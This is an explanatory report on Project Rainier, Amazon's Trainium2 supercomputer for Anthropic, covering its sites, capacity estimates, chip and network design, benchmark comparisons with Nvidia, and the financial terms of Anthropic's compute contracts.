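# Project Rainier: Amazon's Trainium2 supercomputer for Anthropic

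## What Project Rainier is, where it stands and how large it is

Project Rainier is a group of data centres in the United States that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, built for the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic uses it to create new versions of its Claude models and to run the current ones for customers. The data centres contain Trainium2, an AI chip that Amazon designed. Amazon named the project after Mount Rainier, a volcano visible from Seattle.

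*Compute* is the computing capacity that AI models need, measured in operations, chips or electrical power. An *accelerator* is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Trainium2, Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Accelerators do two kinds of work. *Training* sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *Inference* runs the finished model to produce answers, which happens every time somebody asks Claude a question.

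Chip counts are a poor way to compare sites because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large data centres, therefore converts chip counts into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. One H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and a Trainium2 performs roughly two-thirds as many. The Semafor journalist Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported an Amazon engineer's figure of 1,300 exaflops for Rainier. Spread over a million chips, that is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, assuming the engineer also meant 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the world's stock of delivered chips at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The other common measure is *IT power*, the electrical power available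 to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead.

### From bare land to a million chips

Land clearing began near New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County, Indiana, in February 2024. AWS announced Project Rainier on 3 December 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS details Project Rainier AI compute cluster* (2024), AWS planned to spread hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips across several locations, partly because that makes it easier to find enough electricity. AWS promised more than five times the performance of the system Anthropic had been using to develop its models, and expected to finish in 2025.

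On 29 October 2025 Amazon declared the project "fully operational", with nearly half a million chips. This applied only to the first stage. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) reported seven buildings at New Carlisle and another 23 to come. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the seven buildings were already running in June 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months by then.

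The next milestone was a million chips, and the sources disagree about when Anthropic reached it. Amazon expected Claude to be on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Albergotti reported on the day of the activation that Claude was already on a million. SiliconANGLE read the million as a forecast for the New Carlisle campus alone. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed the total, writing that it was using "over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude", but it did not say where they were.

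### Which sites belong to it

Amazon is inconsistent about whether Project Rainier extends beyond Indiana. It describes Rainier as spread across multiple data centres and calls St. Joseph County, Indiana, "one of the Project Rainier sites". Yet AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in an October 2025 interview quoted by Epoch AI that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. If the whole project had nearly half a million chips, essentially all of them were there.

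The most likely explanation is that Amazon counts only the chips in the first seven New Carlisle buildings but uses the name Project Rainier for more than New Carlisle. Amazon also has not updated its count. In April 2026 it still described Rainier as a cluster of nearly half a million chips, while Anthropic, announcing the same agreement, put its own total at over a million.

*Amazon’s Constellation of Compute*, which summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, places Rainier in Mississippi as well as Indiana. An unnamed source told Albergotti that it was in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Albergotti wrote that nobody had reported the Pennsylvania location before, and he gave neither a town nor a size for it.

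The size of the Mississippi sites is easier to estimate because there are buildings to observe. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* describes a campus in Canton with five buildings in operation since about June 2025. Epoch estimates it at 214,000 H100-equivalents, 284 MW of IT power and $10.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* covers a second Mississippi campus, with four buildings in operation since about May 2026, and estimates it at 171,000 H100-equivalents, 228 MW and $8.6 billion. Epoch considers both campuses "likely" parts of Project Rainier and marks Anthropic's use of them as speculative.

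The million-chip figure is a rough check on that guess. If each Trainium2 chip is equivalent to two-thirds of an H100, the New Carlisle buildings that Epoch counts as running in December 2025 would have held about 700,000 chips. Adding Canton brings the total to slightly over a million. So if Anthropic did reach a million chips in 2025, as Amazon expected, it probably needed a second site, and Canton is about the right size. This is weak evidence at best, because Epoch's estimates have wide margins of error and New Carlisle alone could have held a million chips by the spring of 2026.

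Amazon has announced a further 2.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Indiana, with "the same advanced infrastructure that powers Project Rainier". The shared design does not make the new sites part of Rainier, and Amazon describes the investment as additional to the one in St. Joseph County.

### How large New Carlisle is

New Carlisle is the one site that everybody agrees on, and the one with the best record of growth. These are Epoch AI's estimates, with the last row a projection:

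| Date | Buildings running | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 300,000 | 398 MW | $15.1 billion |
| December 2025 | 11 | 471,000 | 626 MW | $23.7 billion |
| March 2026 | 16 | 686,000 | 910 MW | $34.5 billion |
| October 2026 | 18 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
| March 2028 | 32 | 1,746,000 | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion |

At the start of November 2026, this made New Carlisle the largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI tracked. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, ranks it ahead of Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (946 MW), and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (824 MW). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. By the end of November, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, and New Carlisle was second.

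It did not lead in computing capacity at any point that month. On 6 November, a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, which compared computing capacity, called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the Memphis site moved ahead in June 2026, when it reached 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's late-November ranking lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000, Abilene at 1,019,000 and New Carlisle at 818,000. Rankings by power and by computing capacity differ because of the chips. New Carlisle gets about 0.8 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, while Colossus 2, with newer Nvidia chips, gets about 1.2.

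New Carlisle had been the fastest AI site earlier, according to a June 2026 Epoch AI analysis, from June to October 2025, from December to February, and from March to late May 2026, with Microsoft's Atlanta site and Meta's Prometheus leading in between. This casts some doubt on Amazon's statement that Rainier was larger than any other AI cluster in the world when it launched. Microsoft's site had passed New Carlisle two weeks before the October announcement, with about 370,000 H100-equivalents to New Carlisle's 300,000. Amazon's statement is correct if the launch was in June, or if Canton is counted as part of Rainier.

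These rankings deserve little weight when the gap is small. Epoch AI reports that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. IT power is also a capacity, so a site may draw much less on an ordinary day.

The 2028 projection is even less certain, although its power figure has decent support. Epoch AI bases that figure on an air-quality permit filed in May 2026, which suggests about 2.3 gigawatts for the whole facility. The table's 1,925 MW excludes cooling and overhead, for which Epoch usually adds about 20% at Amazon sites. Adding that gives 2.3 gigawatts, which is consistent with the "more than 2.2 gigawatts" in press reports. Epoch's speed estimate for the new buildings assumes they will use Trainium3, the successor to Trainium2.

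The date is the least reliable part of the forecast. Epoch AI bases it on the first 16 buildings, which took 22 months to go from visible foundations to operation. It applies the same interval to foundations it says were visible in May 2026, but in its log for 3 June it described the same land as bare. Epoch has also pushed back earlier forecasts. In June 2026 it expected New Carlisle to pass 800,000 H100-equivalents that month and Canton to reach 514,000 by September. It later moved the New Carlisle date to October, and in July it was projecting March 2028 for Canton.

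### Eleven billion dollars or thirty-nine

Press reports often describe New Carlisle as an $11 billion campus, while Epoch estimates its capital cost at $39.3 billion. Both figures can be right. Amazon announced the $11 billion as an investment in St. Joseph County in 2024, before any building was running. Epoch's estimate covers 18 buildings and their contents as of October 2026. For the seven buildings that were open when reporters wrote of an $11 billion campus, Epoch's estimate is $15.1 billion, so most of the gap comes from the campus's growth since then.

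The remaining difference of a few billion dollars is probably due to what each figure includes. Epoch's cost estimates are proportional to IT power, at about $38 million per megawatt, so they almost certainly cover chips and servers as well as buildings and wiring. Amazon's $11 billion may not have included all the chips. Epoch's rate is also nearly the same for Colossus 2, which runs on Nvidia hardware, so it looks like a general price for AI data centres. Amazon could well have paid less because it designs its own chips. Neither figure is an audited account of what Amazon has spent.

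### What the chips do

AWS announced Rainier in 2024 mainly as a cluster for training AI models, which it said would be one of the world's largest. By the time the cluster opened, Amazon was describing it as being for both training and inference, without saying how much of each.

The only breakdown of how the chips were used comes from Albergotti, who reported in October 2025 that most of them served inference. In the evening, when fewer people use Claude, Anthropic switched some of the chips to training runs, then paused those runs during the day when demand returned. Albergotti does not say how many chips were switched. If he is right, the half a million chips were not all working on one training run, at least in the autumn of 2025, and the cluster's size is a poor guide to the size of any model trained on it.

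Later statements confirm that the chips are used for both training and inference, but don't give the proportions. Anthropic said in its April 2026 announcement that it uses the chips to train and serve Claude. On an undated AWS page, James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, says the same of "almost a million" of them. Amazon adds that feedback from Claude's training workloads goes into the design of its next chips, so Anthropic was clearly still doing serious training on Trainium in 2026. There is some indirect evidence that inference also kept a share of the hardware. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that growth in consumer use had hurt Claude's reliability, especially at peak hours, so it had little reason to take chips away from customers during the day. But this evidence concerns Anthropic's computing across all suppliers and can't replace a figure for Rainier. As of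 early December 2026, the October 2025 report is still the best evidence on the split, though the cluster has more than doubled in size since then.

### Farmland, water and electricity

The New Carlisle campus covers 1,200 acres of former farmland, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), and Amazon and some of its neighbours disagree about its effects. Amazon says that outside air cools the buildings, with no cooling water used from October to March and only a few hours' worth on an average day in the warmer months. In October 2026, the company told the county's water advisory board that the site would need less water than it had first expected, as ABC57's *Amazon details water and energy usage at New Carlisle data center* reported. Amazon also points out that it matched all the electricity its operations used in 2023 and 2024 with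 renewable energy, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't show which power stations supply Indiana. Thorsberg (2026), in *AI Impact on Fossil Fuels and Water Resources in Indiana*, argues that the AI boom is keeping the state on fossil fuels for longer, with hidden water use. Amazon has since promised $1 billion over five years to communities with its data centres, partly to keep energy affordable, as CBS News' *Amazon vows $1 billion for data center towns* reported. In July 2026, residents and environmental groups asked the state to refuse Amazon a permit that would permanently affect nearly five acres of wetlands, because they said the company had already broken state environmental rules, according to ABC57's *Public voices concerns as Amazon seeks permit to impact wetlands*. In November, ABC57's *Where's the Water?* found that homeowners near the site were still having trouble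 with their wells, a year after the station first covered the problem.

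## How the Trainium2 chips compute and communicate

A language model's weights form large tables of numbers, called matrices, and both training and inference consist mostly of multiplying matrices. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), a technical analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that matrix multiplication accounts for more than 80% of the operations and power in modern language-model work. Most of Trainium2's design is meant to multiply matrices quickly and keep the chips supplied with numbers.

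### Inside one chip

Each Trainium2 chip multiplies matrices on eight large cores, while an Nvidia H100 uses 528 small ones. Each core is built around a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* explains how the grid works in the previous generation, and Trainium2 uses the same method. The core loads a 128-by-128 block of one matrix into the grid, one number per multiplier, then streams the second matrix through. Each multiplier multiplies the incoming number by the one it holds and adds the product to a running total. The finished totals collect in a small memory beside the grid. Software cuts larger matrices into blocks and adds up the results. Keeping a block in the grid saves many trips to the chip's main memory, because the core can use the block hundreds of times after loading it once.

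Each core's grid has 16,384 multipliers and, according to AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI*, runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second. Each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so a core does about 79 trillion operations a second and the chip's eight cores together do about 630 trillion. AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* gives a slightly higher total of 667 trillion for 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, each multiplier handles two pairs per cycle, and AWS lists 1,299 trillion operations a second for the chip.

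Some steps in a language model aren't suited to the grid, so each core has three other units. A vector unit handles calculations in which each result depends on several inputs, such as turning a list of scores into proportions. A scalar unit applies a function to one number at a time. The third unit has eight small processors that run ordinary C++ code for anything else. The grid and the other units work in parallel, so the vector unit can process the scores for one block of text while the grid multiplies the next.

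The chip also has dedicated circuits for exchanging data with other chips. On an Nvidia GPU, the same cores calculate and communicate, so programmers have to decide how many to assign to communication, which is hard to get right. Patel and colleagues consider Amazon's design cleaner but see a risk in so much specialisation, because Amazon had to set the proportions of the different units long before it knew which models would run on them. If models change, some units will sit idle while others slow the chip down.

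The chip has 96 GB of memory beside its cores, which it can read at 2.9 terabytes (TB) a second. Reading all of it once takes about a thirtieth of a second. This read speed is often the main limit on how fast the chip can generate text.

### From 16 chips to a million

The largest models don't fit in one chip's 96 GB of memory, so they have to be split across several chips. Amazon puts 16 chips in a server and joins four servers into an *UltraServer* of 64 chips, which fills two racks. Fast direct links called *NeuronLink* connect the chips. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Rainier mainly uses the 64-chip version because the models that Anthropic runs need the larger group.

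The 64 chips in an UltraServer form a 4×4×4 torus. The 16 chips in each server form a four-by-four grid. Every row and column closes into a ring, so the chip at the right-hand edge links directly to the one at the left-hand edge. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture* shows further rings joining the chips in the same position in each of the four servers. Every chip therefore has six direct neighbours, and data can reach any other chip in six hops or fewer. Nvidia instead uses central switches that connect any GPU in the group to any other.

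A chip's four links inside its server carry 128 GB a second each, and its two links to other servers carry 64 GB a second each:

4 × 128 + 2 × 64 = 640 GB a second

AWS lists 1,280 GB a second because it counts both directions. The links between servers are slower because each chip has a limited number of data lanes, which Amazon had to divide between NeuronLink and the outside network. If all the links had been equally fast, Amazon would have had enough lanes for a group of only 32 chips. Patel and colleagues think the larger group with uneven speeds is probably the better choice for the biggest models.

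However, if one chip in the torus fails, the other 63 can do no useful work until somebody fixes it or the job moves elsewhere. This is one reason not to make the group much larger. The links should rarely fail, because Amazon uses copper cables, which are far more reliable than optical ones but only work over short distances.

Data leaving an UltraServer travels over *Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA)*, Amazon's own network, which connects UltraServers within and between buildings. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* gives EFA's speed as 12.8 trillion bits a second per UltraServer, or 25 GB a second per chip, which is about 26 times slower than NeuronLink. A chip needs at least 1.6 milliseconds to send a gigabyte over all its NeuronLink connections and at least 40 milliseconds to send it over EFA, long enough for the chip to do 27 trillion operations.

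Amazon describes Rainier as tens of thousands of UltraServers, which overstates the cluster it opened in October 2025. Half a million chips make about 7,800 UltraServers, and a million make about 15,600. The smaller number fits outside estimates of the site's power. Patel and colleagues estimated that an UltraServer needs 48 kW, so 7,800 would need about 375 MW, and Epoch AI put the first seven New Carlisle buildings at 398 MW.

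### Which work has to stay inside an UltraServer

The gap between 640 and 25 GB a second determines how engineers divide a training job. One method, *tensor parallelism*, splits each matrix among several chips. Each chip calculates part of a layer's output, and the chips have to combine their parts before going on. They do this many times for every batch of text because a large model has many layers. The chips would spend most of their time waiting if they did this over EFA, so engineers keep tensor parallelism inside an UltraServer.

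*Data parallelism* needs much less communication. Each UltraServer, or group of UltraServers, has its own copy of the model and works on its own share of the training text. At the end of each step, the UltraServers exchange their corrections to the weights, average them and start the next step from the same updated model. EFA can carry this traffic because it comes only once per step. If a model is too large for the 6 TB of memory in one UltraServer, engineers can also put successive layers on different UltraServers, because only the output of each UltraServer's last layer has to cross the slower network.

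The headline figures for the cluster are peak speeds, which no real job reaches because they assume that every multiplier is busy in every cycle. Albergotti's article gives 1,300 exaflops (an exaflop is a million trillion operations a second). AWS lists 1,299 trillion operations a second per chip, which confirms that the article's figure is for a million chips working on 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would peak at 667 exaflops. The half a million chips that Amazon announced at the opening would peak at about 650 exaflops even with 8-bit numbers.

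### Why memory can matter more than arithmetic

Nvidia's GB200, which was arriving in data centres at about the same time as Trainium2, is a much faster chip. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, compares one of its GPUs with one Trainium2. It puts the GPU's advantage in 16-bit arithmetic at 3.85 times, although the speeds it lists work out at 3.75. The advantage in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is smaller, at 2.75 times.

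| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | GB200 (one GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 667 trillion | 671 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Operations per byte of bandwidth | 230 | 137 | 313 |
| Chips joined by fast links | 64 | up to 144 | 72 |

The third row shows *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic. For Trainium2, 667 trillion divided by 2.9 trillion is 230. (Patel and colleagues give 225.9.) A calculation that needs fewer than 230 operations for each byte it reads will leave some of the multipliers idle, and only faster memory will speed it up.

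Generating text is often far below that line. A model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chips have to read the weights from memory again for each one. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic intensity is about one operation per byte. An UltraServer can read 186 TB a second, so a hypothetical model that uses a trillion 8-bit weights for every token would need at least 5.4 milliseconds per token. Generating one token at a time, it could give each user at most about 185 tokens a second.

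Companies improve on this by answering many users at once. In theory, the multipliers and the memory are both fully busy when 230 conversations share each reading of the weights. But the chip must also separately read each conversation's own stored data, which grows with the conversation's length. Many recent models are also *mixtures of experts*, which send each token to only a few parts of the network, so fewer tokens share each weight. Patel and colleagues cite this trend as a reason Trainium2's relatively modest arithmetic speed may have been the right choice.

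The same limit affects *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from those that score well. Most of the attempts consist of generated text, so this stage puts the same demands on the hardware as inference. In earlier training on existing text, arithmetic is usually the limit because the chips can process thousands of tokens together. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Anthropic was expanding reinforcement learning more aggressively than any other lab, so it had more use for memory bandwidth than for arithmetic.

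Their argument for Trainium2 is therefore about cost. They concede that Nvidia's hardware is better on most measures and clearly cheaper for a given amount of training arithmetic. But they find that Trainium2 gives more memory bandwidth per dollar of *total cost of ownership*, the full cost of buying, housing, powering and running the hardware over its life.

SemiAnalysis's result, with Nvidia ahead on arithmetic per dollar and Amazon ahead on bandwidth per dollar, is plausible but depends heavily on the chip's price. Going by peak speeds, Trainium2 offers more bandwidth per dollar than a GB200 GPU if it costs less than 36% as much, and more arithmetic per dollar too if it costs less than 27% as much. The result therefore requires a cost between those two figures. Outsiders can't easily check whether Trainium2 falls within that narrow range, because the estimate comes from a proprietary cost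 model that SemiAnalysis sells to clients. When Trainium2 servers launched, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Instances and Trn2 UltraServers for AI/ML training and inference* advertised 30–40% better price performance than AWS's GPU servers of the time. But that is a seller's claim about rental prices, and those GPUs were older than the GB200.

### How the doubts of 2024 have held up

SemiAnalysis was much less enthusiastic when Amazon announced Rainier. Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that the software was weak, that Trainium2 was not a proven training chip and that Anthropic would have trouble making 400,000 of the chips work together.

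They were right about the software, but it mattered less to Anthropic than to most customers. PyTorch is the most popular toolkit for building AI models, and the main way to run it on Trainium was full of bugs. Anthropic could avoid much of this because its engineers could program the chip almost directly. A year later, SemiAnalysis reported that they wrote all their own low-level code for it. Ordinary researchers had to wait for better software. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, tried the newer software on Trainium3 and liked it. It now runs PyTorch in the usual way, but they still found a couple of bugs and thought it far less mature than CUDA, Nvidia's software.

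The doubt about training has only partly gone away. In October 2026 Chen and Patel wrote that Anthropic was using Trainium2 and Trainium3 to run inference for customers and to generate the attempts for reinforcement learning. They considered Trainium historically a poor fit for research training, because researchers constantly try new model designs and need software that supports all of them. Anthropic says it trains Claude on Trainium2, but it hasn't said how fast the chips are at this or how many it uses for one run. The 2024 forecast that most of the chips would go to inference matches Albergotti's report on how Anthropic was using them a year later.

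In their warning about a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips, Patel and colleagues wrote that it would have less raw computing power than 100,000 GB200s. Whether this is true depends on how GB200s are counted. At 16 bits, the Trainium2 cluster reaches 267 exaflops, while 100,000 GB200 modules, which contain two GPUs each, reach 500 exaflops. If each GB200 counts as a single GPU, as in SemiAnalysis's later comparison, the GB200 total is 250 exaflops, slightly less than the Trainium2 cluster. The million Trainium2 chips that Anthropic now uses exceed both GB200 totals.

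Synchronisation is a harder problem than raw speed. Suppose each UltraServer trains its own copy of a model with a trillion weights. Its 64 chips have to send out 2 TB of corrections, at 16 bits each, and then pass on roughly as much again so that every copy receives the totals. That is about 62 GB per chip, or 2.5 seconds over EFA. Adding more UltraServers doesn't shorten this exchange, but it gives each one a smaller share of the batch and so less calculation to do between exchanges, until communication takes up much of the time. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating. Patel and colleagues thought Anthropic would need big advances in asynchronous training, in which groups of chips carry on without waiting for all the others.

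It isn't clear whether Anthropic has made those advances. *Amazon's Constellation of Compute* reports that its co-founder Tom Brown has said only that the company may use all of New Carlisle to build a single system. EFA was still slower than competing networks in September 2025, though improving, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. The uses that SemiAnalysis has since reported also avoid most of the problem, because UltraServers can answer customers or generate attempts for reinforcement learning almost independently, with only occasional updates to the weights. So Rainier can be very useful to Anthropic even if nobody ever trains one model on all of it.

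### The Trainium3 tests of November 2026

SemiAnalysis has since become much more positive. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) wrote in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* on 4 December that Amazon had "finally proven itself". They based this on tests of Trainium3 that Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) had published a week earlier in *AWS Challenger*. The main test replays real sessions of AI coding agents and measures how quickly and cheaply the hardware responds. At every response speed, Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every other accelerator tested except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin.

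EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 achieved up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, the successor to the GB200, when running GLM, an AI model with 744 billion weights. Nearly all of that advantage comes from cost, which SemiAnalysis put at $1.05 per chip-hour for Trainium3 and $2.31 for the GB300, a ratio of 2.2. The rest is the 4% difference in speed given in the headline. The result therefore depends on the same kind of cost estimate as the earlier argument for Trainium2.

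Even so, a tie in speed is impressive for a chip with 4.9 TB a second of memory bandwidth, since even the older GB200 has 8 TB a second. Chen and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In their tests, Trainium3 reached its full memory bandwidth even when moving small pieces of data, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do. Amazon's chip designers helped them check these experiments.

Nvidia's GB300 was clearly faster at starting an answer. In the slowest tenth of cases, users would have waited at least 1.8 seconds for the first token, compared with at least 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. This is probably because the chips have to process the whole prompt before they can generate the first token, and that step depends more on arithmetic, where Nvidia is strongest.

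These results are for inference, so they don't settle the doubts about training, and they are for Trainium3, a later chip than the one in Rainier's first buildings. Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2 at 16-bit arithmetic, but it has nearly twice the 8-bit speed, 70% more memory bandwidth and twice the NeuronLink bandwidth. Its newer UltraServers replace the torus with switches, which suit mixtures of experts better because any chip may need to send data to any other. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) reports that Trainium3 is up to three times as fast as Trainium2 on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Trainium2 would probably have been much slower in the same test, so it could have matched the GB300 on performance per dollar only if it were much cheaper to run than Trainium3.

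## Amazon's chip strategy, Anthropic's suppliers and the concentration of compute

Designing an accelerator costs about the same whether a company makes ten thousand or a million of them. Amazon saves money on each Trainium chip because it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin, but these savings cover the design cost only if Amazon uses a very large number of chips. It therefore needed a customer that would use that many and could work with immature software. Anthropic could do both, and it needed money and computing capacity.

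### What each company gives the other

AWS also needed a large AI customer. Ontiveros and colleagues argued in September 2025 that AWS had fallen behind in AI mainly because it lacked one. Microsoft had OpenAI, which spent more than $10 billion on cloud services, all of it on Microsoft's Azure.

Amazon invested in Anthropic in stages, and in return Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's chips and cloud service. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023, with an option to raise that to $4 billion. In March 2024, Anthropic committed to using Trainium and Inferentia, Amazon's chip for inference. Amazon added another $4 billion that November, bringing the total to $8 billion, and Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner.

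Under the much larger April 2026 agreement, Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more. Anthropic committed to spending over $100 billion on AWS over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. It expected nearly 1 gigawatt of that capacity by the end of 2026. The deal covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option on later generations.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 made the terms clearer. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay the difference if it falls short. It can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. *Anthropic S-1 Shows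 Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon had already invested $18 billion, so Amazon has probably paid the first $5 billion of the promised $20 billion.

The $110 billion is a minimum and the 5 gigawatts a maximum, so they almost certainly describe different amounts of computing. At Epoch AI's rate of about $38 million per megawatt, 5 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion to build, before electricity, so Anthropic would have to spend far more than $110 billion to use all of it.

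Anthropic also helps to design the chips. Amazon describes almost daily contact between Anthropic's engineers and *Annapurna Labs*, the Amazon unit that designs Trainium, on everything from small optimisations to the architecture of the next generation. Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Trainium2 was "converging toward an Anthropic custom-silicon program". They also believed that Anthropic was heavily involved in the decision to connect later Trainium chips through switches. Working with Anthropic makes Amazon's specialised design less risky, and Anthropic gets hardware suited to its models without building a chip company. Ontiveros and colleagues thought Google DeepMind was the only other AI lab with a comparable advantage.

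### Whether the money is circular

The Decoder notes that critics call deals like this circular, because a cloud company gives an AI company money that the AI company then spends on the same cloud. Amazon then reports higher cloud sales, and its stake rises in value as Anthropic grows. Amazon releases its money at milestones as Anthropic takes on more computing capacity, which makes the charge more plausible. Amazon's profits also benefited from a $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

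The charge of circularity, that Amazon is funding its own sales to Anthropic, is mostly wrong. If Amazon pays everything it has promised, it will have invested $33 billion, or 30% of Anthropic's minimum spending on AWS. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and other investors. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit in the second quarter, and spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. It would hardly have bought that capacity if what it already had were idle.

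A better reason to worry is the total Anthropic owes all its suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion, so Anthropic needs to keep growing just to cover those payments, before it pays its staff. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Revenue has grown fast enough so far, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), enough to cover slightly more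 than a year of these payments.

### Trainium beyond Anthropic

In 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues described Anthropic as the only large outside user of Trainium2, with needs well above Amazon's own. Amazon has since tried to build a broader chip business. In December 2025 it moved Annapurna Labs out of AWS to a new organisation under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. According to Xie and colleagues, Annapurna now has its own profit-and-loss account, which gives it a reason to look for customers outside Amazon's cloud.

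OpenAI is the most important new Trainium customer. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI two months before the April deal with Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reports. As part of that partnership, OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon also says that more than 100,000 customers use Trainium, but this is weak evidence of demand for the chip itself. Bedrock runs most of its inference on Trainium, so many of those customers probably chose a model without considering the hardware.

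Amazon now plans to sell the chips to other companies for use outside its cloud. 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call of 29 October 2026, quotes Jassy as saying that customers had asked for this and that Amazon intends to start at the end of 2027. Customers' spending commitments for Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, had grown more than twentyfold in a year. Xie and colleagues think Amazon can make a strong case to buyers because its competitors charge large mark-ups.

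AWS can't keep up with demand from its own customers. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports Jassy's statement that AWS installs an accelerator about every 14 seconds, or some 2.25 million a year, and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. One likely reason to sell chips to others anyway is that buildings and electricity limit AWS more than chips do. A Trainium chip in somebody else's data centre earns Amazon money without using its power.

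The plan could benefit Anthropic by eventually putting Trainium in data centres that Amazon doesn't run. But Anthropic will also have to share the supply of chips, and its influence over their design, with competitors such as OpenAI.

### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic has never relied on Amazon alone. Google invested in it before Amazon did, and Ontiveros and colleagues believed in 2025 that Google Cloud still handled most of its inference. Anthropic has since signed so many contracts that it is easy to confuse the computing capacity it has ordered with the capacity it can use.

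| Supplier | Signed | In operation or due |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036, for up to 5 GW | Over a million Trainium2 chips in April 2026; nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 due by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 with Google, plus $161.2 billion in equipment leases from Broadcom | Google's TPUs already in use; several more gigawatts due from 2027 |
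| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 | Amount in operation not published |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | Over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1; full capacity due in December 2026 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion US building programme | First sites due in 2026 |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW of GPUs | Due in 2027, at sites not yet chosen |
| Lambda | $35 billion | Texas site under development |

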